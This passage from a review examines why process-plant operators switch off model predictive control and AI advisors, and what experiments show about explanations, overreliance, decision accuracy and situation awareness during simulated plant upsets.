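In *Plant + Control System + Human*, Krebsbach and Musliner (2003), who visited more than five refineries and spent over a week on formal observation, describe advanced control as all or nothing. While it is on, operators take no part in the functions it controls, and when it is off, they have to do everything. Operators typically turned it off in abnormal situations.

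The handover could come at a bad moment because the controller had been running the unit close to several limits at once to maximise profit, so conditions could deteriorate quickly when one of its assumptions failed. Krebsbach and Musliner present anecdotes instead of counts, and they had helped to develop an alternative system. Still, their account shows why low use of MPC does not always indicate distrust. A practitioner quoted in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* says that MPC is not designed for abnormal situations at all. If so, operators are right to switch it off in those situations.

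*Switching off*, by the consultant Boder, gives the fullest list of reasons why operators turn automation off, drawing on his 39 years of work with industrial control and digital systems. In his experience, the most common problem is that operators gradually narrow the limits within which the controller may move. At one refinery where a large optimisation system had been off for a long time, he found that operators had tightened the limits on nearly all the underlying controllers until the optimiser had no freedom left.

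The effects of such small changes multiply. If operators halve the permitted range of each of five variables, only about 3% of the original combinations remain (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). Each change may look prudent to the shift that makes it, but months later the crew finds that the controller does nothing useful and turns it off.

Other causes lie with the engineers. The controller may lack a constraint that the crew considers important, or may push the unit towards the wrong limit. Its model may fit the feed rate of two years ago but not the current one. Some operators miss the training because they are on leave or usually work outside, and Boder considers it reasonable for them to switch off something they do not understand. Operators also tend to turn off the whole controller when one part works badly, so large controllers are affected more than small ones.

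Some operators prefer to run the unit themselves. Boder compares them to drivers who dislike cruise control, and says that training operators and showing them the benefits usually helps. He is an advanced control engineer, so his list may favor the controller more than a list written by operators would.

### Telling the reasons apart

Poor accuracy is the most obvious reason not to use an AI model, but engineers and operators may measure it differently. Suppose a fault detector checks the plant once a minute and gives a false warning in only 0.1% of checks, or about 43 times in 30 days. If the plant has one real fault in that time and the detector catches it, 98% of the warnings are still false. Lee and See report that trust tends to drop steeply below a certain reliability, with estimates from different experiments ranging from 60% to 90%. To the operator, this detector would be far below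 that range, despite its 99.9% success rate on normal data.

Accurate advice can still come too late or take more effort than it saves. Lee and See point out that operators may trust automation and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it. John Lee found that people monitored automation more often when they did not trust it, which adds to their work. Boder expects operators to switch off any advanced control that does not make the unit easier to run, even if it saves the company energy.

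The effect of blame on operators' use of automation is harder to document. In another pasteurisation experiment that Lee and See review, participants could hand the pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person but was actually the same controller. Trust was more closely related to the decision to hand over control when participants thought they were handing it to a machine. This may be because people feel they share responsibility with a colleague but carry it alone with a machine, though the experiment did not test this directly. The explanation fits the position of an operator who has to account for an off-specification batch, when "the software recommended it" may not be an acceptable answer.

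Concern about losing skill has some basis. The practitioner in Control Global says that operators quickly lose their feel for how far to move the valves when MPC is out of service. Those who run the unit by hand on quiet shifts may be keeping in practice for when they have to. Computerisation can also take away sources of knowledge. In field research that the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff published in 1988, one operator recalled judging a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and said, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells." Zuboff also found that some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers, while those who had used computers before were more accepting.

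Boder's list does not include fear of job loss. This is only weak evidence that the fear is rare, because operators have little reason to mention it to a consultant whose task is to get the controller running again.

The plant's records can show the same entry, that the system was off, for any of these reasons. The circumstances around the entry may help to tell the reasons apart.

| Reason for non-use | Possible sign | Likely remedy |
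|---|---|---|
| Poor accuracy | Operators switch it off after large prediction errors | Update or replace the model |
| Late advice | Operators have already acted when it arrives | Predict earlier, or drop the application |
| Lost control | Operators tighten the limits or turn off the whole controller | Let them take over one part and leave the rest running |
| Blame | Use falls after a colleague gets into trouble for following advice | Agree beforehand who answers for bad advice |
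| Conflicting targets | Operators intervene near a limit that matters to them | Add the limit, or settle which target comes first |
| Extra work | Use falls on busy shifts | Remove checks, screens and manual entries |
| Fear for jobs or skill | Operators choose manual control on quiet shifts | Schedule manual practice, and be clear about staffing |

Explaining a single recommendation would not remove any of these causes. It could help operators notice an inaccurate model sooner, or give them something to cite when a manager questions their decision. But it would also give operators who are short of time more to read.

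### How much does opacity matter?

Kotriwala and colleagues take the opposite view and see the opacity of AI models as one of the major obstacles to their use. They also argue that a model can score well in tests because of a hidden bias in its data and then fail in the plant. If so, a good record is not enough to justify trust, and operators have good reason to want to know how the model works.

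Some evidence on model predictive control (MPC) suggests that operators are more likely to keep automation on when they understand it. Guerlain and colleagues found displays that made the controller hard to understand, and Boder has seen untrained operators switch it off. Experiments also support the link. According to Lee and See, trust falls during a lasting fault only until people understand the fault and learn to accommodate it, and people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand.

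The most direct recent comparison is much too small to be conclusive. Apak (2026), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, tested two versions of an AI advisor with three experienced operators of a press line at a car manufacturer, which is not a process industry. One showed only warnings and error codes, and the other added causes, an indication of confidence and recommended actions. Each operator handled four simulated faults with both versions.

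Apak observed that operators' trust was more balanced with the explained version and that they needed less effort to interpret the warnings, but the paper doesn't give the scores. The operators also faced the same faults twice, so practice may have helped them with whichever version came second. Most importantly, the explained version told them what to do, which could have made the work easier even without explaining the cause. Apak also noticed that operators could react badly to a correct warning if it interrupted production, a reaction that had nothing to do with opacity.

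Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023) examined 48 articles in detail for *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, a review focused on air traffic control and similar work. They found the evidence on whether explainability affects trust inconclusive. They also concluded that developers need information about a model's internal operations, whereas end users need information about its results and behaviour, and that telling people about a model's limitations and possible failures can increase acceptance.

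Opacity therefore probably does discourage use, but it may help operators most to understand when the automation fails. Krebsbach and Musliner give an example from a catalytic cracker, the refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into petrol and other light products. A control loop adds hot catalyst whenever the temperature in the reactor's riser pipe drops. This works as long as the air supply is constant. When a blower failed and the unit lost half its air, the temperature dropped and the loop added catalyst, which made the imbalance worse. The official procedure was to enter an abnormally low temperature target so that the loop would stop adding catalyst.

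"The valve opened because the temperature fell" would have been a faithful explanation, and any operator could have understood it, but it would not have warned them that the move was wrong. To recognize the error, they had to know that the loop assumed a steady supply of air.

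## Do explanations lead to better decisions?

People can understand an explanation and still not notice that the AI's advice is wrong, so researchers also measure decisions directly. They give all participants the same task and AI advice, show explanations to only some of them, and compare how often each group decides correctly.

Underreliance, the opposite of overreliance, means rejecting good advice. An explanation that simply makes people agree with the AI more often will reduce underreliance and increase overreliance. If the AI is usually right, the total number of correct decisions will still rise. The most informative experiments therefore count the two errors separately.

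### Circuit boards at a Siemens factory

The best result for explanations comes from an electronics factory, not a process plant. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 Siemens employees in Zug, Switzerland, who had an average of 13.8 years of work experience. Each had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects.

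All the workers saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI quality score from 0 to 100, and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap showing where on the board the AI suspected the defect.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
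| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. The heatmap raised it by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 12). This increase is about 1.0 times the spread of the workers' individual results, and researchers conventionally call a ratio above 0.8 large. Workers in both groups took about five seconds per board, so the heatmap did not slow them down.

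At these rates, an average worker made about 13 mistakes in 200 boards with the score alone and about three with the heatmap. The rates also imply that the AI was wrong on only five boards, so nearly all of the improvement came from workers overruling fewer correct scores. The heatmap group also caught more of the AI's mistakes, but five boards are a small sample for estimating how well people catch mistakes in general.

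The researchers didn't tell any of the workers how accurate the AI was. Workers who knew that it was right on 195 of 200 boards might have followed it without a heatmap and done almost as well as those who had one. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain required an explanation and how much required only a reason to believe the AI's score.

Senoner and colleagues expected the heatmap to help experts because they could compare it with what they knew about the product. But when the researchers repeated the task with people recruited online without this knowledge, the heatmap still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, so it probably helped mainly by showing people where to look.

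### Radiologists and the AI's mistakes

In the same paper, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The heatmap raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, a gain of about half a standard deviation. They followed 82.1% of the correct predictions when they had the heatmap and 72.4% when they did not.

However, radiologists with the heatmap overruled only 50.8% of the wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those without it. The paper concludes that explanations make experts more likely to overrule wrong predictions, but this was true only in the factory. The difference among radiologists could be chance, because the AI was wrong on just five of the X-rays. The heatmap could also be less useful for X-rays, because a faint shadow on a lung remains a matter of judgement even when the radiologist knows where to look, while a missing component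 is then obvious.

Either way, the radiologists made more correct decisions overall because the AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays. Reporting only accuracy would have hidden the possible increase in overreliance.

### Feature weights for a hydraulic system

A much smaller experiment used a task closer to the work of a process plant. In *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe G. (2021) asked 24 chemical engineering students to judge whether a valve, a pump or a cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, had a minor fault or had failed. Ten of the students had worked in process operations.

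The students worked through 48 cases, 12 with each of four displays: no explanation, a chart of feature weights, a set of if-then rules, and both together. A decision aid gave its own answer in each case and was right in 40. The researchers simulated the weights so that they could control them, and made the aid's mistakes visible in its reasoning. In half of the wrong cases the aid used sensors that the company's instructions did not allow, and in the other half it gave too much weight to an unreliable reading.

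None of the explanations had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, reliance, trust, workload or response time. With the feature weights, the odds of a correct judgement were 1.52 times as high as without an explanation, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). For rejecting wrong advice, the odds ratio was 1.43, with a confidence interval from about 0.6 to 3.4, which is compatible with a substantial benefit or some harm. Each student saw only two wrong answers per display, and 24 people are too few to establish whether the explanations help.

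The students' training may also have left little for the explanations to add. The students had learned to read five values from the graphs, compare each with a threshold and average the resulting probabilities. Someone who does all of that already has an answer and can compare it with the aid's answer without studying the aid's weights.

### Apartment prices and an absurd bathroom

Earlier experiments with the general public were large enough to detect smaller effects. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's whole formula, which for example added $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight features, but both versions gave the same prediction for nearly every apartment.

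In the apartment experiments, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. Brorsson and colleagues tested the same ability with a hidden forecast. But this ability did not lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the formula followed the model no more closely than people with the opaque eight-feature version, although most would have done better by copying its predictions.

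The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not, even though the formula showed why the price was so high. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, gave the same result.

The most likely reason is that the formula gave people too much to read, so they overlooked the unusual apartment. In the fourth experiment, a note drew attention to unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of showing the formula almost disappeared. In the third, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than people in the earlier experiments had. This suggests that in a control room, a short warning that the plant is in an unusual state may help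 more than a full account of the model's calculation. The benefit could be smaller there, because an operator would recognise an unusual plant state more easily than a layperson recognises an unusual apartment.

### Explanations compared with a confidence score

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in all the experiments that had made explanations look useful, the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it. In one test with fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI 75%. Under these conditions, anything that makes people agree with the AI will improve their results, whether or not it explains anything.

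They therefore chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some saw the AI's answer with its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a short argument.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Those who also saw an explanation reached 88%, which was not significantly different. The results were similar on the other two tasks, and explanations that one of the researchers wrote by hand did not help significantly either.

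The overall figures combine two opposite effects. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less for book reviews because most of its mistakes there were easy to spot.

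They also tried to reduce overreliance by showing reasons for the AI's second most likely answer, as well as its first, when its confidence was low. People then agreed less often with uncertain advice, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

The Siemens workers already had a score showing how certain the AI was, and the heatmap still helped them. Explanations can therefore help even when people have a confidence score, at least when the explanations show where a visible defect is.

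### The average over 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average results by the spread of individual results and corrects for small samples. Positive values mean people with AI did better than the comparison.

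| People with AI compared with | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever was better | −0.25 | −0.21 |

Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI advice considerably improved people's decisions, but that on average the person or the AI, whichever was better at the task, would have done better alone. Explanations made no significant difference to either result. The team suggests that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work.

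That advice may go too far. The averages combine experiments with different tasks, participants and kinds of explanation, so they can hide a large benefit in one setting. Nearly 98% of the variation in the second comparison reflects real differences between results rather than chance. The averages also leave out the Siemens experiment, which came out after the search ended. They are good evidence that adding an explanation does not automatically improve decisions, but they don't rule out that some explanations do.

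Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered much more. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment with bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In the same setup with fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

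If this also holds for operators, their own knowledge of the process may protect them from bad advice more than an explanation can. Operators who lose practice would then become worse at supervising the software as well as at manual control.

### Newer experiments and the question of skill

Experiments up to 2023 mostly counted correct decisions made while the AI was present. More recent work also measures what people can do once the AI is no longer available. *Contrastive explanations* give reasons for the AI's answer over a particular alternative. Gentile, Donmez and Jamieson (2023) applied them to industrial maintenance in *Human performance consequences of normative and contrastive explanations*. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) adds a prediction of the answer the person would probably have chosen, and the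 explanation then addresses the difference between that answer and the AI's.

In an experiment with 628 people, some explanations contrasted the AI's answer with the one the person would probably have chosen. Compared with explanations that only justified the AI's answer, these improved people's ability to decide on their own, without reducing the accuracy of their decisions with the AI. In a pulp mill, if an operator usually responds to a rising Kappa number with more cooking, such an explanation might say why the software recommends a lower feed rate this time. The software would need to predict accurately what the operator was going to do, and experienced operators in one crew may do quite different things.

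This result changes the case for explanations more than the evidence on accuracy does. Explanations that don't improve today's decisions could still be worth having if they keep operators able to run the unit by hand. However, an improvement measured in one online experiment may not last through months of shift work.

People and AI working together may also be getting better. In the results Vaccaro and colleagues collected, the average difference between the performance of people and AI together and that of the better of the two alone rose from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in the first half of 2023. The researchers treat this as only a possible sign of progress because the tasks and models also changed over those years. For industrial operators, the newest comparison is still Apak's test with three people on a press line, in which the version with explanations also recommended actions.

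### Making the answer cheaper to check

These results may be mixed because an explanation helps when it makes the AI's answer easier to check. If it only makes the answer more convincing, people will accept both good and bad advice more often.

A simple calculation shows how the two differ. Suppose that advice has a probability q of being wrong and that following wrong advice causes a loss L. A check costs c in time and effort, and it reveals a mistake with probability d. If a check never leads anyone to reject good advice, it is worth making when

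c < q · d · L

An explanation can reduce the effort of checking advice by showing where to look, or make errors easier to catch by supplying evidence that separates right from wrong answers. But it can also make a person believe the advice is less likely to be wrong when its accuracy hasn't changed, and that person will then check less often.

The argument works well for a heatmap over a visible defect. The worker can look at one spot to see whether a component is missing, instead of comparing the whole board with the reference picture. This check takes a second or so and is nearly always conclusive. People without experience of the product can do it too, which fits the result from the online participants.

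A heatmap is less useful when the AI has missed a defect, because there may be nothing highlighted to check. An unmarked board could even encourage the worker to stop looking. The highlighted words in the beer reviews had a similar weakness, because a reader who saw the positive phrases in colour could accept the AI's answer and overlook a negative ending that contradicted it.

Now suppose that software forecasts a rise in Kappa from 30 to 34 over the next six hours and lists the sensors that most influenced the forecast. The operator cannot yet see the true value, but can check whether one of the listed sensors is broken, which would catch forecasts that rely on a false reading. The list would not show that the model had learned a misleading relationship, or that the latest load of wood chips was wetter than usual. Checking it also takes time, because the operator has to open each sensor's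 curve. The list therefore makes a few kinds of mistake easier to find, but c stays high and d stays low for the rest.

The forecast would be easier to check if it came with an intermediate prediction. If Kappa follows the usual first-order curve with a time constant of two hours, a rise of 4 after six hours implies a rise of about 1.7 after the first hour, which an operator could compare with the next measurement. Waiting for that measurement would take an hour in which the crew might already have corrected the process, and a noisy measurement might not clearly show a rise of 1.7. The check would also miss a forecast that is right about the first hour and wrong about the sixth.

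The argument fits most of the experiments, though few of them set out to test it. It explains the large gain at Siemens, the weak effect on logic questions (where checking an argument means solving the problem), and the better result on book reviews with obvious mistakes. It fits the hydraulic experiment less well. The explanations there exposed the aid's errors and the students knew the rules it had broken, yet they did not reject wrong advice significantly more often. A direct test would vary how long an explanation takes to check while keeping it equally convincing, and count how many mistakes people catch.

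### More correct decisions and larger losses

Even if explanations clearly improve the accuracy of operators' decisions, they can leave a plant worse off, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. Without explanations, operators follow 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they follow 95% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. The share of correct decisions rises from 78% to 88.5%, but operators follow seven wrong recommendations instead of four, and those three extra mistakes could do more harm than the explanations prevent.

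In this example, we assume that rejecting a right recommendation leads to a wrong decision, and that rejecting a wrong one leads to a right decision. Rejecting a right recommendation causes a loss of 1 unit, such as some wasted steam. Following a wrong one causes a loss of 20 units, such as several hours of product outside its specification.

| | Without explanations | With explanations | Follow everything | Ignore everything |
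|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 72 | 85.5 | 90 | 0 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 6 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 88.5 | 90 | 10 |
| Loss from missed good recommendations | 18 | 4.5 | 0 | 90 |
| Loss from followed bad recommendations | 80 | 140 | 200 | 0 |
| Total loss | 98 | 144.5 | 200 | 90 |

The explanations raise the number of correct decisions from 78 to 88.5, but they also raise the losses from 98 to 144.5, because following three more bad recommendations adds 60 while following 13.5 more good ones subtracts only 13.5. In an experiment that measured only accuracy, the explanations would look like a success. Operators who followed every recommendation would have the best accuracy and the highest losses. With these losses per mistake, they would lose least by ignoring the software, since a recommendation is worth following only if its chance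 of being right exceeds 20/21, or about 95%.

The explanations reduce losses as long as following a bad recommendation costs less than 13.5 / 3 = 4.5 times as much as rejecting a good one. Engineers can calculate this limit for any experiment that reports the two acceptance rates. For the radiologists it is about 13, although a false alarm and a missed lesion are not equally harmful. For the Siemens workers there is no limit, because the heatmap reduced both kinds of error.

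The example is simpler than a real plant, where an operator who rejects a bad recommendation may do something worse, and where safety systems limit the damage from some mistakes. The consequences of an error also depend on the state of the plant, so the same explanation could be useful in steady production and harmful near a safety limit. Vaccaro and colleagues note that most experiments use a single measure of accuracy, and they recommend measures that account for how serious different errors are.

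If an explanation left acceptance of right recommendations at 80% but cut acceptance of wrong ones from 40% to 10%, operators would make 81 correct decisions, fewer than the 88.5 in the example, but their losses would fall to 38.

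## What does AI advice do to operators during a plant upset?

Wrong advice can do the most harm during an upset, when the plant is close to its limits and the operator has little time to check anything. Researchers from Turin, Dublin and elsewhere tested how AI advice affects people in this situation, using the simulated formaldehyde plant in which one participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window. Several papers analyse the experiment, and they sometimes disagree.

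### Four groups and three failures

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 92 volunteers, whose average age was 25. Most were studying for a master's degree in chemical engineering, and a few were PhD candidates or professors. After 35 to 50 minutes of training, each person ran the plant through three failures, which took 15 to 18 minutes each. The researchers formed four groups of 23 and gave each group one more aid than the group before.

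| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | On paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

The advice appeared in a box on the same screen as the alarm list. The software that generated it combined a model of the plant's physics with reinforcement learning. The advice gave the cause of the fault, the likely consequences and the steps to take, with exact settings where possible. For the first failure, for example, it could recommend switching the nitrogen control to manual and setting the flow to 5.6 cubic metres per hour. Participants could still open the full procedures.

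The first two failures involved a methanol tank. Nitrogen flows into the tank to keep the pressure up while a pump draws methanol out. If the pressure falls too far, air can enter the tank and form a flammable mixture, or the tank can implode. In the first failure, the automatic nitrogen control stopped working, so participants had to set the flow by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply itself failed. Participants had to switch to a backup, which started slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime.

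The third failure was much harder. A cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than a person can handle them. Nobody could repair the fault from the control room, so participants had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute, by which time a field operator would have fixed the cooling.

All participants faced the failures in this order, so the hardest came when they had the most practice but were also the most tired. By then, the group with AI advice had already seen the software handle two failures well, which could have encouraged them to depend on it.

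### Faster reactions without fewer errors

Comparing groups 3 and 4 shows the effect of the advice most directly. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports average times for 21 people from each group.

| Measure | Without advice | With advice | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| First failure: switch to manual control | 276 s | 107 s | below 0.01 |
| First failure: set the correct nitrogen flow | 339 s | 259 s | 0.07 |
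| Second failure: switch to manual control | 267 s | 63 s | below 0.01 |
| Second failure: "response time" | 361 s | 155 s | below 0.01 |
| Third failure: switch to manual control | 190 s | 117 s | 0.14 |
| Third failure: "response time" | 788 s | 680 s | 0.08 |

In the first two failures, people who received advice took manual control about three minutes sooner than those who did not. Part of the difference arose because time was measured from the start of the fault, and the software could identify the fault before any alarm sounded. An early warning that gave no cause or recommendation might have saved much of the same time.

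*Managing the unexpected*, a 2025 analysis of 87 participants from all four groups, also found that people with advice recovered faster and had fewer alarms in the first two failures. In the second, they also chose more accurate settings, and the consequences for the plant were less severe. But the error rate (the share of people who failed to regain control of the plant) did not differ significantly between groups 3 and 4 in any of the three failures. In the first failure, nearly everyone succeeded, which left little room for improvement.

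The same analysis examined which behaviours predicted errors and found no discernible connection between errors and reaction time, the measure that the advice improved most.

In the third failure, the only significant difference was that people with advice acknowledged more alarms. They may also have done worse on response time, shown in the last row of the table. Mietkiewicz and colleagues treat a shorter response time as better, but in the 2025 analysis, the response time for this failure is how long the participant kept the temperature under control, so longer is better. If the earlier figures use the same definition, people kept control for about 11 minutes with advice and 13 minutes without it, though this difference could be due to chance.

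The researchers also fitted two statistical models to estimate each group's probability of success in the third failure.

| Group | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no added aids | 22% | 31% |
| 2: alarm priorities | 52% | 38% |
| 3: on-screen procedures added | 36% | 43% |
| 4: AI advice added | 31% | 45% |

In the Bayesian network, people did best with alarm priorities and paper procedures, and the AI advice brought no improvement, whereas in the logistic regression every added aid helped a little. But the regression appears to treat the group number as a quantity from 1 to 4 with a single coefficient. Such a model assumes that each added aid shifts the odds in the same direction, so it could hardly show that one aid helped and the next one hurt. The steady improvement in the regression is therefore weak evidence that the AI advice was useful.

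### What an alarm flood does to attention

The simplest aid, coloring alarms by priority, has the best evidence in the hardest failure. Group 2, which saw alarms in yellow, orange or red, made significantly fewer errors than group 1 (p = 0.034), and the color coding was the only difference between the groups. The paper lists 31 tests for this pair of groups, so one or two results below 0.05 would be likely by chance alone. Still, group 2 also kept the reactor under control for longer, and the consequences for the plant were less severe, although the difference in severity narrowly missed significance.

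A rough calculation shows why colours could matter so much. In industry guidance, an alarm flood commonly means that one operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes. If reading, judging and acknowledging an alarm takes 30 seconds, ten alarms leave only five of those minutes for running the plant. Forty alarms would take 20 minutes, so the operator would have to skip most of them, and priorities make it easier to skip the less important ones.

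AI advice could have the same benefit if it replaced other reading, but in this experiment it came on top of the alarms and the procedures. It also changed as the process changed. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) observed in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* that people had difficulty following the recommended settings precisely during the flood. They conclude that the software needs to allow for the time a person takes to act. A setting that is right when it appears may be wrong by the time an operator has read it, found the control and typed it in.

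The number of alarms was also the strongest predictor of errors in the Bayesian network. This does not establish that alarms caused the errors, because an overheating reactor sets off more alarms. But real accidents suggest that the display can matter. According to Amazu and colleagues, overlapping displays made some critical alarms hard to identify before the 2005 explosion and fire at the Buncefield oil depot in England.

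### Was the work easier?

In a 2024 study by Mietkiewicz and colleagues, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Only frustration was significantly lower with AI advice. The overall score did not differ significantly (p = 0.59), although the paper concludes that the advice reduced workload.

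Smartwatches recorded a lower heart rate in the group that received advice. The difference was borderline significant, but the first analysis did not account for each person's normal heart rate. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, corrected for this with data from 41 people. After this correction, the difference in heart rate was not significant (p = 0.148), and skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly either.

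One measure that did differ was pupil size. During critical alarms, the pupils of people with advice were 5% to 9% smaller (p = 0.003). Pupils widen with mental effort, so the researchers take this as a sign that the advice made the task less demanding. But pupils also react to brightness, and people with advice spent more time looking at a different part of the screen. Their pupils may also have been smaller because they were less engaged. Judging by the degrees of freedom, the researchers treated 91 measurements from at most 41 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The advice probably made the work less frustrating, but the evidence that it reduced mental effort is weak.

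### Knowing less about the plant

Situation awareness means knowing the plant's present state, what that state means and where the plant is heading. After each failure, participants rated their own situation awareness, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. During the failure, a researcher also asked three questions without pausing the simulation and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The group with advice scored significantly lower overall on these questions.

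Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on the advice, and that those who worked through the ordinary procedures took longer but understood the situation better. They recommend using advice mainly when there is too little time for the full procedure. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the eye-tracking study, claims in its abstract that awareness increased, but its results report a decrease. The preprint reports better overall performance without advice, while the journal version reports better performance with it.

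A more serious problem is that the two groups answered different questions, as the design paper by Amazu and colleagues shows.

| When | Question without advice | Question with advice | Score with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling the alarm | Which alarm needs checking first, and why? | What is the AI support about? | Lower |
| Planning | Why did the alarm sound, and what will you do? | What did the AI suggest, and was it clear what to do and why? | No significant difference |
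| After acting | What will now change in the system, and why? | The same question | Lower |

The first two comparisons mean little because describing a suggestion is a different task from explaining an alarm. The third question was the same for everyone, and people with advice still did worse on it, so differences in wording cannot explain the whole difference. Scoring bias might explain it, because the researchers who scored the answers knew which group each person was in.

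This third question also matters most in a slow process, because an operator who cannot say what an action will change has no expectation to compare with the next hour's trend and will be slow to notice that the action was wrong.

When the 2025 analysis added the questionnaires to its regression, higher self-rated awareness was associated with fewer errors, and higher workload with more. But participants gave these ratings after each failure, and participants who had just let a reactor overheat were likely to remember understanding less than they did.

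The experiment cannot show how much participants overrelied on the advice, because the researchers did not deliberately give wrong advice. Following good advice without working out the reason may be sensible when a tank is losing pressure. The loss of awareness becomes a problem when the advice is wrong or stops, which no group experienced.

Eye-tracking recordings show that some people followed only the suggestion box, some used only the procedures, and others checked one against the other. Abbas and colleagues compared six people more closely and noticed that those who knew the industry better tended to prefer the procedures. Across the whole dataset, however, people more familiar with control rooms made more use of the advice, so it is hard to predict from these data what experienced operators would do.

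### No group isolates the explanation

Groups 3 and 4 differed only in the suggestion box, so the comparison is a fair test of the box as a whole. But the box provided an early warning, a cause, the consequences, a list of steps and exact settings all at once, and no group received the steps without the cause or vice versa. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the explanations contributed to the faster reactions or the lower awareness. Apak's test on a press line had the same weakness.

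The parts of the box could have had opposite effects. Reading that a control valve had failed might have helped participants understand the tank, while a finished list of steps might have removed their reason to think about it. Abbas and colleagues found that people who considered the advice easier to understand also scored higher on the awareness questions, which fits this idea. But people who already understood the plant would probably also find the advice clearer.

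Two more groups would separate these effects. One would see the same warning, steps and settings without the cause. The other would see the warning and the cause but have to find the steps in the procedures. If this last group did better than group 4 on the question about what will change, the ready-made steps would be the likely reason for the loss of awareness.

### The ironies of automation

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which drew heavily on process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation can weaken the people who supervise it. She argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that the designers do not know how to automate, which are usually the hardest. The operator also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails, although people are bad at watching for rare events and lose skills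 that they do not use.

Automation can leave operators with little practice at handling upsets. Suppose a unit has 20 upsets a year, divided evenly among five crews, so each crew handles four. If automation deals with 95% of them, one a year is left for all five crews. Each crew then handles an upset about once every five years, and it will probably be an unusual one, because the automation deals with the ordinary ones. As Bainbridge pointed out, the most successful automation may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

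She also distinguished long-term skill from knowledge of what the process is doing at the moment. Operators build this knowledge by making predictions and decisions during the shift. Some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before they took over. Someone who has only been watching lacks this knowledge when an alarm suddenly requires a decision. Researchers later called this the out-of-the-loop problem.

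AI advice is a milder case than full automation because the operator still moves the valve. But the operator can skip the diagnosis, which is how operators form an up-to-date picture of the plant. In the first failure of the formaldehyde experiment, people with advice opened fewer procedures, and eye tracking showed that they looked more at the suggestion box. Both findings fit Bainbridge's account, as does the lower score on the question about what would change next.

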